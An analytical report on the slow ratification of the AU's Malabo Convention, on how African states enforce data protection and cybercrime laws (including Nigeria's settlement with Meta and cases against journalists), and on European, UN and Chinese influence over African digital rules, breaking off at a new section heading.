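In *The Pan-African Parliament's Unfinished Legislative Mandate*, Zhizhi, Abah and Zhizhi (2026) argue that states withhold ratification on purpose. They use the term "ratification sovereignty" for when a government keeps taking part in an institution and paying for it but refuses to ratify the treaty that would give it real authority. Their case is a different treaty from the same 2014 summit as the Malabo Convention. It would give the Pan-African Parliament, now an advisory body, some power to make laws. Some writers also call this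 treaty the Malabo Protocol. It needs 28 ratifications and had 15 in October 2024.

The evidence for a deliberate strategy is thin. Zhizhi and colleagues analysed 67 documents about a single institution, all of them secondary sources or public records. Their coding scheme also partly assumes a strategy, because it counts references to "national parliamentary processes", "fiscal constraints" and "domestic consultation" as defences of sovereignty. They give as an example of ratification sovereignty a press release in which Côte d'Ivoire's foreign ministry promised to take the necessary steps. A government that was merely slow would say the same things, so the method cannot distinguish strategy from delay.

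The ratification record of the parliament treaty suggests that fear of losing control was not the main cause of delay. Unlike the Malabo Convention, the parliament treaty would give law-making power to a continental body, so that fear should have made its ratification much slower. Yet the two treaties gathered fifteen ratifications at almost exactly the same speed, with the parliament treaty reaching its fifteenth in July 2023, two months after the Malabo Convention.

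*A non-event*, which draws on interviews, archives and fieldwork in Addis Ababa, traces how Ethiopia's government repeatedly decided over fifteen years not to ratify the Maputo Protocol, the AU's treaty on women's rights. It ratified quietly in 2018, with a long list of reservations, the formal statements by which a state excludes parts of a treaty. Nobody has done similar research on a government that stayed out of the Malabo Convention. Reservations could also ease some concerns about that convention. The Kenyan brief suggests that Kenya attach a declaration affirming its sovereignty over national security data.

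Findings about human rights treaties apply only partly to the Convention. The same institutions draft both kinds of treaty, and the same cabinets and parliaments approve them. The Convention's data chapter also resembles a human rights treaty because it gives people claims against the state and creates a regulator that ministers may not instruct. These provisions could worry governments that watch their citizens closely. In October 2025, a vice-chairperson of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights described growing state surveillance, often without judicial oversight, as allAfrica reported.

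Human rights treaties mostly restrict what governments may do, whereas the Convention's cybercrime chapter requires them to give police and judges new powers. Even the data chapter allows exceptions for defence and public security. Governments therefore give up less control by ratifying the Convention than they would with most of the treaties in the statistical studies, and for some it may be an opportunity to gain powers.

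### What a state gains by joining

The Convention reserves almost no benefits for its parties except the right to propose amendments. It has no staff of its own and no fund to help poor states set up data protection authorities. Its rules on sending data abroad treat all AU members alike. Article 10 requires organisations to declare transfers to countries outside the African Union, so sending data from Ghana to Kenya, which is not a party, is no harder than sending it to Zambia, which is. Joining also makes it no easier to obtain evidence from abroad, because the Convention only encourages agreements on mutual legal assistance.

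Older treaties suggest that governments ratify faster when they have more to gain from it. The African children's charter of 1990 took more than nine years to enter into force (Maluwa, 2020, *Reassessing Aspects of the Contribution of African States*). The UN convention on children's rights, which the charter supplemented, entered into force within ten months. Governments that had ratified the UN treaty had already gained most of what they could from committing themselves to children's rights. The Constitutive Act, which created the AU, needed ratification by two thirds of the continent's states and entered into force in under eleven months. A state that stayed out risked losing its place in the organisation that was replacing the Organisation of African Unity.

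The table compares eight treaties by what a government gives up and what it receives only if it joins. The last two columns are a rough reading of each treaty's terms.

| Treaty | Entry into force | What a party gives up | What only parties receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU Constitutive Act | 10 months | Some authority to a new organisation | Membership of the AU |
| Free trade agreement | 14 months | Control over many tariffs | Lower tariffs in other parties' markets |
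| African Medicines Agency treaty | 33 months | Little | A say in the agency and its work |
| Democracy charter | 60 months | Freedom from outside scrutiny of elections and coups | Little beyond reputation |
| Malabo Convention | 107 months | Control over a data regulator | The right to propose amendments |
| African Road Safety Charter | 121 months | Little | Almost nothing |
| Free movement protocol | 4 ratifications in 7½ years | Control over who may enter and settle | Free movement for their own citizens |
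| Malabo Protocol | 1 ratification in 10 years | The final say over who is prosecuted for international crimes | A court open to their cases |

The three treaties ratified fastest all offer something a government cannot get from outside. Governments will give up a good deal of control in return, as the free trade agreement shows. Ratification has almost stopped where the loss of control is large and the reward is uncertain or politically awkward, as with free movement and the criminal court.

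The Malabo Convention and the Road Safety Charter neither threaten a government's hold on power nor reward it for joining, so ratification depended on whether a minister happened to push for it. This explanation best fits both the Convention's slow progress and the odd mix of states that joined. It also fits Kenya, where the Cabinet approved the Convention once somebody had put it on the agenda, but nobody then seems to have been in a hurry. The number of subjects a treaty covers, the age of its text and the state of national law may have decided the matter in particular countries, but they do not distinguish the fast treaties from the slow ones.

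Urgency, as well as reward, affects whether governments ratify. Most early ratifications of the medicines treaty came during the pandemic, although its terms had not changed since 2019.

The Digital Trade Protocol is the hardest case for this explanation. It offers members common rules, yet probably no state had ratified it by September 2026. Its rewards may be too distant, since common rules are worth little to the first few states that adopt them, but the same was true of the free trade agreement, which states ratified quickly.

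## Are digital laws enforced once they are passed?

About four in five African states now have a data protection law. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa all have regulators that investigate violations and issue fines, though none of the three had ratified the Malabo Convention when the AU last published its list. Enforcement still fails in many places because some states have no law, others never set up an agency to apply theirs, and many agencies lack the staff, money or equipment to do their work. A parliament can pass a missing law and a government can appoint a missing regulator, but a weak agency needs more money every year.

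### Laws and authorities

*Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria* (2025) reports that 36 of the AU's 55 members had a comprehensive data protection law in January 2024 and another 16 had made no progress towards one. The total has since risen to 44 or 45. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026) puts it at about 45 after Burundi's National Assembly adopted a law on 15 January 2026, and expected progress on bills in Liberia, Libya, Mozambique, Namibia, Sierra Leone, South Sudan and Sudan.

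Fewer states have a working authority than have a law. CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa*, a dashboard from a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, counted 44 laws and 37 operational authorities in April 2026. The same month, WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) cited a report by the payments company Yellow Card that put the figures at 45 and 39. That leaves seven states with a law but no working authority on the first count, and six on the second. CIPIT also mentions "a further" 17 countries without fully operational authorities, but these must include the states with no law, because 37 and 17 add up to the 54 states it covers.

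Comoros passed its law in 2021 but had still not set up its authority four years later, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update* for May and June 2025. The Central African Republic's 2024 law allows fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's turnover, but the government missed its January 2025 deadline for creating the body that would impose them, according to the July and August 2025 issue. The September and October 2025 issue reported that the law the Gambia's parliament passed in September gives this role to the existing Information Commission.

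These counts are a poor measure of how well an authority works. In early 2026 Mauritania's authority sent a delegation to Senegal's to learn how to handle complaints and carry out inspections. An authority at that stage and one that decides a hundred cases a year can both count as operational.

Cybercrime laws are also common. Diallo, using United Nations data, counted 39 countries with such laws in 2023. In a newer but partial survey by the international police organisation INTERPOL, 30 of the 36 responding countries (83 per cent) had a dedicated cybercrime law. The rest relied on older general provisions or were still drafting a law. INTERPOL (2026) adds in its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* that 17 countries passed or amended cybercrime laws in 2025.

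### What police forces say they lack

INTERPOL sent its survey to 49 African member countries in 2025, and 36 replied. Police forces, national cyber security units and judicial bodies supplied the answers. The response rate was 94 per cent in West Africa and 85 per cent in southern Africa, but only 63 per cent in central Africa and 56 per cent in East Africa.

INTERPOL publishes the results as percentages. Almost all of them match a whole number of countries out of 36, so each country probably counted once. On that basis, the last column of the table converts the percentages to numbers of countries.

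| Finding | Per cent | Countries out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Too few digital forensics tools | 94 | 34 |
| Inadequate budget, vehicles, phone-tracking equipment and specialist staff | 78 | 28 |
| Cybercrime unit of more than 100 people | 17 | 6 |
| Forensic units with working knowledge of AI-driven threats | 22 | 8 |
| Intelligence analysts with advanced AI expertise | 8 | 3 |
| Lack of technical expertise is the main barrier to using AI tools | 92 | 33 |

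INTERPOL writes that 8 per cent of intelligence analysts have advanced AI expertise. But its survey asked countries, so the figure more likely means that three countries described their analysts as having such expertise. The share of individual analysts who have it could be much lower.

Police forces also have reasons to report shortages, particularly in a survey that the British government funded and that other donors will read. Few agencies would say they had enough equipment, so the 94 per cent figure is weak evidence of how bad the shortage is. INTERPOL compared the survey answers with data from security companies such as Fortinet and TrendAI, but malware detections cannot confirm how many investigators a country employs. Firmer evidence comes from the size of cybercrime units. INTERPOL reports that many have fewer than ten people, which might be enough in Seychelles but would be very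 few in Ethiopia.

Of the 36 countries, 22 rated their legal frameworks satisfactory or better, but 34 reported a shortage of forensic tools. The same respondents, with the same incentives, were much more satisfied with their laws than with their means of applying them.

Even with better equipment, investigators would face other obstacles. Poor cross-border cooperation was the biggest barrier to successful investigations for 32 countries, and 26 complained of slow data exchange between agencies. In a SIM swap, a fraudster takes control of a victim's phone number. Telecoms companies often refuse to hand over records of these swaps without a court order, which can take weeks to obtain.

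### Nigeria

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) began as a bureau in 2022 and gained its present powers under a 2023 Act. The table shows figures it reported in its *Nigeria Data Protection Commission Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Year | Investigations | Compliance revenue (naira) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 117 | 94.4 million |
| 2023 | 177 | 325 million |
| 2024 | 213 | 1.5 billion |
| 2025 | 146 | 4.99 billion |

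The Commission's revenue more than tripled in 2025, while its investigations fell by almost a third. That revenue includes registration and filing fees as well as penalties, so its growth mainly reflects more organisations paying to comply. The annual report gives no budget, headcount or list of fines, and describes the Commission's approach to enforcement as "restorative rather than punitive".

Other figures from the Commission are hard to reconcile with these. Digital Policy Alert's *Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023 implementation through investigations* records 230 investigations and revenue of 7.2 billion naira, citing a report the Commission adopted on 1 January 2026. A month later the Commission's head, Vincent Olatunji, spoke of 246 concluded investigations and 5.2 billion naira in fees and sanctions, according to Nairametrics' *NDPC says Nigeria's data protection industry now worth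 N16.2 billion* (2026). Some of these totals may cover several years. Olatunji also said the 246 investigations led to 11 major enforcement actions. One was a fine of 766.2 million naira (about $500,000) on the pay-television company MultiChoice in July 2025, for intrusive data practices that included unlawfully sending subscribers' data abroad, as BusinessDay reported.

The Commission licenses private firms, called data protection compliance organisations, to audit companies and help them file annual returns. It had 306 of them in 2025, up from 138 in 2022. This gives a small regulator many more inspectors than it could employ, although the audited companies pay for the work. By 2025 the Commission had registered 38,661 organisations that handle significant amounts of data, but it received only 3,327 audit returns for 2024–2025, down from 4,691 the year before. Some smaller organisations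 may not have to file. Government bodies filed only 42 of the 2,224 returns that the report breaks down by sector, even though in 2025 the president ordered all ministries and agencies to comply with the Act.

Some Nigerian lawyers have limited confidence in their institutions' capacity to regulate AI, according to *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić, 2026). Twenty-seven lawyers answered open questions through an online form in the first half of 2024, and seven more took part in a focus group. The 27 were volunteers from a WhatsApp group of about 400, so their views may not be typical. They also answered before there was a decision in the Commission's largest case, against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

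Three Nigerian regulators have fined Meta since 2024. The largest fine, $220 million, came from the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, and Meta said this fine could threaten its ability to stay in Nigeria, according to Techpoint Africa (2025). The Nigeria Data Protection Commission fined Meta $32.8 million, and the advertising regulator imposed the third fine. People of Color in Tech (2025) reported that Meta lost a court appeal over $290 million in fines and then threatened to shut down Facebook and Instagram in the country. The $290 million is probably the total of all three fines rather than the amount covered by the appeal, because the data protection case was still before a judge at the time.

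The NDPC opened its investigation in September 2023 and issued its final orders on 18 February 2025. It found that Meta had not obtained proper consent from Nigerian users for advertising based on their behaviour. Besides the fine, it ordered Meta to obtain that consent, assess how its algorithms affect human rights and democracy, stop collecting data on people who do not use its services, and stop sending data abroad without approval. Meta sued, arguing that the Commission had denied it a fair hearing.

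The two sides settled on 30 October 2025, before the judge ruled, and the court adopted the settlement four days later. Its terms stayed private until the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times obtained certified copies, which allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026) describes. The Commission set aside its orders and gave up the right to bring new proceedings on the same matters. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, agreed to pay the Commission's lawyers and promised its "best endeavours" to improve its data practices. The settlement replaced the order to stop unapproved transfers with a promise of "safeguards" and dropped the orders on non-users' data and public education.

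The Commission disputes that it cancelled the fine. Its spokesperson said that it had reduced the amount, that Meta had paid part of the money to the government, and that joint projects such as privacy campaigns on Facebook covered the rest (TheNigeriaLawyer, 2026). The Commission has not disclosed how much Meta paid. Premium Times described a settlement with no payment except legal fees, so the two accounts agree only if the parties arranged the payment separately. At the exchange rate implied by the MultiChoice fine, Meta's fine was about ten times the Commission's entire compliance revenue for 2025. If Meta paid that year and the Commission counted the money as revenue, Meta can have paid only a small part of the fine.

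The Commission had some reasons to settle. Settling avoided a possible ruling that it had treated Meta unfairly, which would have weakened its later cases, and the Act requires it to consider cooperation and other mitigating factors. But a group of data privacy lawyers argues that the Commission had no power to compromise the fine and has threatened to sue. The stronger criticism is that Nigeria gave up specific orders and a large fine in exchange for promises that mostly repeat Meta's existing duties under the Act.

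### Kenya

Kenya's data protection authority, the ODPC, issued more than 110 decisions in 2025, by Tech Hive Advisory's count. Many of them concern individual complaints against local organisations. In early 2026 the ODPC fined a school for publishing a child's examination results in a newspaper without parental consent. It later fined a healthcare provider 500,000 shillings, a little under $4,000, for using a former employee's data commercially, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)*.

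Kenya's courts have handled some of the biggest cases. One court ruled that Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency, had collected Kenyans' biometric data unconstitutionally, and the ODPC then confirmed that the data had been deleted. The High Court awarded 9.9 million shillings to 11 subscribers whose privacy the telecoms company Safaricom had violated, or 900,000 shillings each, nearly twice the healthcare provider's fine. It also suspended an AI-assisted service for reading medical scans over alleged breaches of health and data protection law. Another ruling confirmed that the ODPC can decide complaints and impose fines, but that only courts can rule on constitutional violations.

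The ODPC's most obvious weakness is that it depends on the Treasury for money. The policy brief that Naliaka describes, on Kenya's delay in joining the Malabo Convention, recommends letting the ODPC keep a set percentage of its fines and registration fees. This would protect it from a government that wanted to punish it by cutting its budget. It would also give the regulator a financial interest in finding violations, which companies would raise on appeal.

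Fines would probably bring in little. Even if all 110 decisions in 2025 had ended in a fine of 500,000 shillings, which is unlikely, the total would have been 55 million shillings (roughly $425,000), and the ODPC would keep only a share. Registration fees are the better part of the proposal because they are steadier and do not depend on the outcome of any case.

### South Africa

South Africa's president signed the Protection of Personal Information Act in 2013, but it did not take full effect until 1 July 2021, according to Baker McKenzie's *Key Data and Cybersecurity Laws*. That wait of more than seven years was almost as long as the Malabo Convention's, even though the Act needed no other country's consent.

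The Information Regulator, which enforces the Act, has tried to avoid depending on complaints. In early 2026 it began sending notices that gave selected organisations 14 days to submit a full report on their compliance, including their reasons for any use of data that relies on their own "legitimate interest" instead of consent. It warned that it might inspect premises afterwards. This approach suits a regulator with few inspectors because the organisations do most of the work, but it relies on them to report their own failings.

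The regulator has acted against public bodies too. In July 2023 it issued its first fine, of 5 million rand, to the Department of Justice for not complying with an earlier notice to fix its security after a cyberattack. In mid-2026 it issued an enforcement notice against Central Johannesburg TVET College, a public training college, for disclosing employees' personal data.

### What ratification adds

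States that ratified the Convention are slightly more likely to have a data protection law. Of the sixteen that were parties in July 2024, all but Mozambique and Namibia have one (88 per cent). If the continental total is 45, 31 of the other 39 AU members have one (79 per cent). One fewer law among the parties would almost close the gap. The treaty also cannot have caused laws that were passed before it, as in Senegal and Ghana.

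Namibia has been a party to the Malabo Convention since 2019 and Mozambique since 2020, and both were still working on their data protection bills in early 2026. The Republic of Congo became a party in October 2020 but did not inaugurate its data protection authority until early 2026. Enforcement has occurred in both parties and non-parties. Angola, a party, fined a technology company $505,000 and a digital centre $112,000 in mid-2026. Uganda, a non-party, secured its first criminal conviction under its data law in July 2025, when a court jailed a director of a digital lender for using personal data without consent.

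Niger provides the clearest test of what the treaty can do. It joined in 2022, and République du Niger's *Loi n° 2023-31 modifiant la loi n° 2022-59* (2023) attached its data protection authority, the High Authority for the Protection of Personal Data, to the presidency. On 8 June 2026 the military government abolished the authority by decree, along with eight other bodies including the water and transport regulators. Benin Web TV's *Niger* (2026) describes the decree as part of a drive to cut public spending. The ministries of justice and the interior took over the authority's functions, so the interior ministry, which runs the police, now helps supervise how the police and others use personal data.

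The Convention requires an independent authority, so Niger appears to be in breach. Since leaving ECOWAS, Niger is also no longer bound by the bloc's data protection act. Another party to the Convention could raise the matter with Niger, but the Convention sets no penalty. Nigeriens can cite the Convention in a legal argument, but ratification gave them no way to enforce it.

Cooperation between regulators does not depend on the Convention. The Network of African Data Protection Authorities admits authorities from countries that are not parties, and Nigeria hosted more than twenty authorities at the network's conference in May 2025. Nigeria has since signed agreements with the authorities of Morocco and The Gambia, though neither country was a party in July 2024. Foreign governments also look at national law. Colombia has proposed recognising Kenya and South Africa as safe destinations for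 personal data, although neither had ratified the Convention.

Ratification might help most with money. A party must give its data protection authority the staff, equipment and funds it needs, so if Kenya joined, the ODPC could cite a treaty duty when it negotiated with the Treasury. The Democratic Republic of Congo, Lesotho and Madagascar have ratified the Convention, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)* (2026), and Gabon has announced plans to. If all three have deposited their instruments, the Convention has at least 19 parties, which makes the campaigners' figure of 20 look more credible.

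### Laws used against critics

Some governments that struggle to investigate online fraud have used cybercrime laws against journalists and critics. In Nigeria, Section 24 of the Cybercrimes Act of 2015 made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages or false ones meant to annoy. The ECOWAS Court of Justice ruled in March 2022 that the section violated freedom of expression and ordered Nigeria to change it. Parliament narrowed the section in early 2024. That May, police detained the investigative journalist Daniel Ojukwu for more than a week, alleging offences under the same Act, after he reported on suspected corruption in a government office.

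Kenyan police arrested the software developer Rose Njeri in May 2025 after she built a website that let people email parliament their objections to a finance bill. Prosecutors charged her under the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act with interfering with a computer system, and a court dismissed the case in June.

Ratifying the Convention has not prevented such cases. In January 2022, two months before Niger became a party, a court there convicted the journalists Samira Sabou and Moussa Aksar under the cybercrime law after they shared a report on drug trafficking. Parliament removed prison sentences for online defamation and insult later that year, but the military government restored them in June 2024. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Niger* (2026) records that the authorities kept detaining journalists and activists in 2025, though such arrests do not always involve cybercrime charges.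 *Niger Strips Exiled Opposition Leader of Nationality* (2026) reports that the government accused an exiled opposition leader, Djibrine, of spreading information "likely to disturb public order". That wording closely matches an offence in the cybercrime law, but the government stripped Djibrine's nationality under a 2024 order on terrorism suspects.

Zambia, another party, passed a new Cyber Crime Act in 2025. Its government classified the misuse of AI-generated content as a national security threat before the August 2026 election, and its communications regulator stepped up enforcement, including what Tech Hive Advisory calls "media interventions". A deepfake of a candidate could do damage in an election, but officials could use the same powers to suppress satire or unwelcome reporting.

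Chad may go further by giving such powers to its data protection authority. In early 2026 its Senate adopted a bill that would add cybercrime, social networks, AI systems and the "protection of the national information space" to the authority's responsibilities. The authority would then police what people post while also being the body they are meant to turn to when the state misuses their data.

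## Which outside governments, donors and standard-setters shape African digital rules?

Foreign governments and international bodies influence many of the digital laws that African police and regulators enforce. European institutions rely mostly on treaties, market rules and training. China's influence comes more from loans and equipment, while US influence comes through American technology companies and, since late 2025, conditions on health aid.

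### How the influence works

Treaties are the most formal route for outside influence. A state that joins one has to bring its laws into line with its terms, and in return it can ask the other parties for help.

The EU can shape African digital rules through access to its market, without any agreement. European data and AI law covers companies in Nairobi or Lagos that sell to people in the EU, so those companies must meet European rules whatever their own parliament decides. A government that copies the European model saves its exporters from following two sets of rules. Critics of this "Brussels Effect" say that European rules can fit poorly in countries with different social norms and economies and less capacity to enforce them (summarised in Okolo and Raji, 2026, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*).

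Loans and equipment shape digital rules gradually. A government that borrows to build a network or data centre often buys from the lender's own companies. Replacing the equipment later is expensive, so the supplier's decisions about where data is stored and who can access it are hard to change by law. Donors can also influence rules directly by attaching conditions to their funding.

Foreign experts also train judges and police officers and comment on draft bills. A ministry with two or three specialist lawyers may find it easier to adapt a donor's text than to write its own.

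Technical standards are the least visible route for outside influence. International bodies publish specifications, governments cite them in tenders, and suppliers then have to meet them. A country can adopt a standard it had no part in writing. Okolo and Raji similarly complain that AI principles, including those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are spreading although most African, Asian and Latin American states had no part in creating them.

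### Treaties open to African states

The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has more African parties than any other outside digital treaty. Six African states were parties in 2023, and INTERPOL counted 13 African ratifications in its 2026 report. The Council of Europe's *Parties to the Convention on Cybercrime* lists Benin, Cabo Verde, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Mauritius, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, São Tomé and Príncipe, Senegal, Sierra Leone and Tunisia. Seychelles became the fourteenth on 17 September 2026, according to *Convention on Cybercrime* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl.

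A state outside Europe normally needs an invitation to join the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. The invitation lasts five years and gives the state an observer's seat on the committee that oversees the treaty, and possibly training, according to CADE's *Seychelles invited to join Budapest Convention on Cybercrime*. Seychelles took about 15 months to accept. Kenya, Malawi and Mozambique held open invitations in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Burkina Faso and Niger let theirs lapse in December 2024 and April 2025 (Council of Europe, 2025). South Africa helped draft the convention and signed it in 2001 but has never ratified it.

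Unlike the Malabo Convention, the Budapest Convention gives its parties a legal basis for requesting evidence from a state with which they have no other agreement. It also has each party name a contact point that answers urgent requests day and night, which Malabo does not. Seychelles made its police cybercrime unit the contact point and its General Prosecutor's Office responsible for extradition and mutual legal assistance.

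The other big advantage is that the United States is a party to the convention, since American companies hold much of the evidence African police need. INTERPOL found that police forces lack clear legal channels for requesting data from companies such as Meta. Joining the convention does not fully solve this, because African parties still use its contact points inconsistently. A newer protocol on electronic evidence could also help. Cabo Verde, Ghana, Mauritius, Morocco and Sierra Leone had signed it by June 2026, but none had ratified it.

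Convention 108, the Council of Europe's treaty on personal data, has five African parties. Senegal, Mauritius and Tunisia joined before Cabo Verde, according to the Council of Europe's *Cabo Verde joins the data protection and cybercrime conventions*, and eucrim's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals* lists Morocco's accession in May 2019. The main attraction of joining is greater legal certainty for sending data across borders, as ITWeb Africa reported when Mauritius joined. EU law also requires the European Commission to consider membership when it decides whether data can flow freely to a country, which helps members but does not guarantee approval.

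The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. At the ceremony, 21 African states signed, which matches INTERPOL's figure. Mauritius signed that November, and Madagascar, Botswana and Gabon signed in September 2026, bringing the total to 25, according to Overheid.nl's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Algeria, Egypt, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa, which were all still outside the Malabo Convention in July 2024, signed on the first day.

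No African state has ratified the UN Cybercrime Convention. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect and had three by December 2026, from Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam (Propp 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). It would let parties share electronic evidence of serious crimes and could serve as a legal basis for extradition, as Azerbaijan has declared it will. All three ratifying states have refused to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes under the treaty. The United States has not signed, so the treaty would not oblige American authorities to help African police obtain data from American companies.

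The UN Cybercrime Convention began as a Russian proposal, and early drafts alarmed civil society groups and technology companies. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that states failed in January 2026 to agree on how outside groups may take part in the parties' meetings. Some proposals would restrict references to the situation in particular countries, which could stop a press freedom group from raising, for example, Niger's use of its cybercrime law against journalists.

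No African state has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. It had 21 signatories in October 2026, and only the EU had ratified it, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The lack of African signatures is little evidence of how interested African governments are, because the Council of Europe explains that countries outside the negotiations can join only after the treaty enters into force. That requires five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five.

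### What a small ministry gains and pays

The table sets out the bargain from the point of view of a justice or communications ministry with few lawyers.

| Treaty | African membership | What it offers that the Malabo Convention does not | Main work for the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | 14 parties | A legal basis for evidence requests to more than 80 states, urgent contact points, access to training | Secure an invitation, pass matching crimes and police powers, staff a contact point, answer foreign requests |
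| Convention 108 | 5 parties | A stronger case for receiving personal data from Europe | Pass a data law; its protocol also requires an independent authority |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | 25 signatories, no parties | Evidence sharing and a possible basis for extradition, once in force | Pass matching crimes and powers, prepare for foreign requests |
| Council of Europe AI convention | None | A say in how the parties apply it, once in force | Address risks from public bodies' AI, choose how to cover private companies |

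Most of the drafting is done only once, but prosecutors must keep spending time on other states' requests, and a small country cannot control how many arrive. The work the AI convention requires depends partly on how a country chooses to cover private companies. Norway has promised to apply the treaty's principles to them directly, while Ukraine will use "other appropriate measures", which gives it much more discretion.

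EU Cyber Direct argues that the Budapest and Malabo conventions complement each other and that African states would benefit from ratifying both. The two differ in scope, since the Budapest Convention, unlike the Malabo Convention, has no rules on online commerce or data protection authorities. The AU Commission, an observer on the Budapest committee, has run the African Forum on Cybercrime with the EU and the Council of Europe since 2018. The forum promotes both treaties.

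The cybercrime treaties also overlap, which makes a second one easier to join. The UN convention's definitions largely mirror those of the Budapest Convention, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* reports that about 85 per cent of the world's states had drawn on the Budapest text in their own laws by the end of 2025. That figure comes from the Council of Europe, which has an interest in showing the treaty's reach. Even so, a ministry that drafts one good cybercrime law has probably done much of the work for all three treaties.

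The EU isn't a neutral adviser on this point. Its diplomats have promoted the Budapest Convention as the main global instrument against cybercrime, and its member states opposed Russian attempts to replace it, as EU Cyber Direct itself describes. The argument still holds for the content of the treaties, but it is weaker for staff time, because each treaty needs its own cabinet paper, parliamentary debate and, later, meetings.

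### Do rival treaties explain the delay?

EU Cyber Direct reports that some African governments see the Budapest Convention as a competitor to the Malabo Convention because other regions had little part in writing it. But Malabo parties are more likely than other AU members to belong to the Budapest Convention, the opposite of what we would expect if this rivalry had held the Malabo Convention back. Seven of the sixteen Malabo parties on the AU's July 2024 list now belong to the Budapest Convention (44 per cent), compared with seven of the other 39 AU members (18 per cent). The gap narrows to 37 and 19 per cent if the Democratic Republic of Congo, Lesotho and Madagascar are counted as Malabo parties, as later reports suggest.

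The timing is also evidence against rivalry between the Malabo and Budapest Conventions. When the Malabo Convention entered into force in June 2023, Morocco and Nigeria were the only AU members that had joined only the Budapest Convention, while 38 had joined neither. Côte d'Ivoire, Rwanda and São Tomé and Príncipe, which had already ratified the Malabo Convention, later joined the Budapest Convention. Cabo Verde joined the Budapest Convention first.

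The UN convention is even less likely to have caused the delay, because the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, 18 months after the Malabo Convention took effect. A few governments may, however, have waited for the outcome of the UN talks. Eight of the 16 Malabo parties have signed the UN convention, compared with 17 of the other 39 AU members.

These comparisons cannot rule out a smaller effect. States that join one treaty may be more inclined to join treaties in general, and Morocco and Nigeria could each have chosen one over the other. The treaties could also plausibly compete for officials' time. Kenya received its Budapest invitation around October 2024 and its Cabinet approved the Malabo Convention in 2025, but it had joined neither by September 2026.

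Since June 2023 the Budapest Convention has gained eight African parties, while the Malabo Convention has gained one confirmed party and three reported ones. This fits the view that governments ratify sooner when they get something in return. Competition from the Budapest Convention could slow further ratification of the Malabo Convention, but it explains little of the delay in the nine years before June 2023.

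According to Chatham House, many African governments see China and Russia as key partners on cyber security, while others prefer Western ones. But governments have not split into two separate camps over cybercrime treaties. Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Mauritius, Morocco, Nigeria and Rwanda have joined the Budapest Convention and signed the UN cybercrime convention, which two-thirds of EU members have also signed.

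### European and British training

The EU and the Council of Europe have paid for cybercrime training since 2013 through a series of projects called GLACY (Global Action on Cybercrime). The largest, GLACY+, ran from 2016 to 2024 with a worldwide budget of about €19 million, and was followed by GLACY-e. INTERPOL lists the African countries in GLACY+ as Benin, Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Ghana, Mauritius, Morocco, Nigeria and Senegal. Trainers worked on legislation, electronic evidence and international cooperation.

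Seven of those eight countries, all but Burkina Faso, are now parties to the Budapest Convention. A separate EU programme, Cyber4Dev, focused on national cyber security policy and incident response rather than on the treaty. It worked in Botswana, Mauritius and Rwanda and later in The Gambia, Malawi, Mozambique, Congo and Seychelles, and three of these eight are parties. The difference may mean that treaty-based training persuades governments to join, but it's at least as likely that the Council of Europe spends its money in countries that have already decided to join.

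The EU also supports the AU directly. It runs the Policy and Regulation Initiative for Digital Africa (PRIDA) with the AU Commission to help governments develop digital policy. This gives the EU a role in African rule-making before any state is asked to ratify a treaty.

Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office funds the African Joint Operation against Cybercrime, a police programme run by INTERPOL. It also paid for INTERPOL's 2026 report. INTERPOL acknowledges the funding but does not give the amount. In December 2025 the programme held its first workshop on extracting evidence from mobile phones, in Harare. According to the latest membership lists, Zimbabwe belongs to neither the Budapest nor the Malabo Convention, so treaty membership was not a condition for hosting it.

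Police from 18 African countries and Britain also took part in INTERPOL's Operation Serengeti 2.0 between June and August 2025. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) credits the operation with 1,209 arrests and $97.4 million recovered, and argues that governments should judge cooperation by results like these instead of by the number of agreements they endorse. That is a fair point, but an arrest only begins a case, and the article accepts that investigators still need lawful powers and admissible evidence. Both depend on national law and, across borders, often on treaties.

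### Chinese finance and equipment

Chinese lenders and companies have built much of Africa's telecoms infrastructure. At a summit with African leaders in Beijing in September 2024, China pledged 360 billion yuan (about $50 billion) over three years. The pledge covers every sector, so it does not show how much will go to networks or data centres.

China influences African digital rules indirectly, through the Chinese systems that ministries buy and the cost of replacing them, whereas European training comes with a model law. China's influence is harder to measure than treaty membership, and it may matter more in a country whose data protection authority has no engineers to inspect what a supplier has installed.

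### American health aid and patient data

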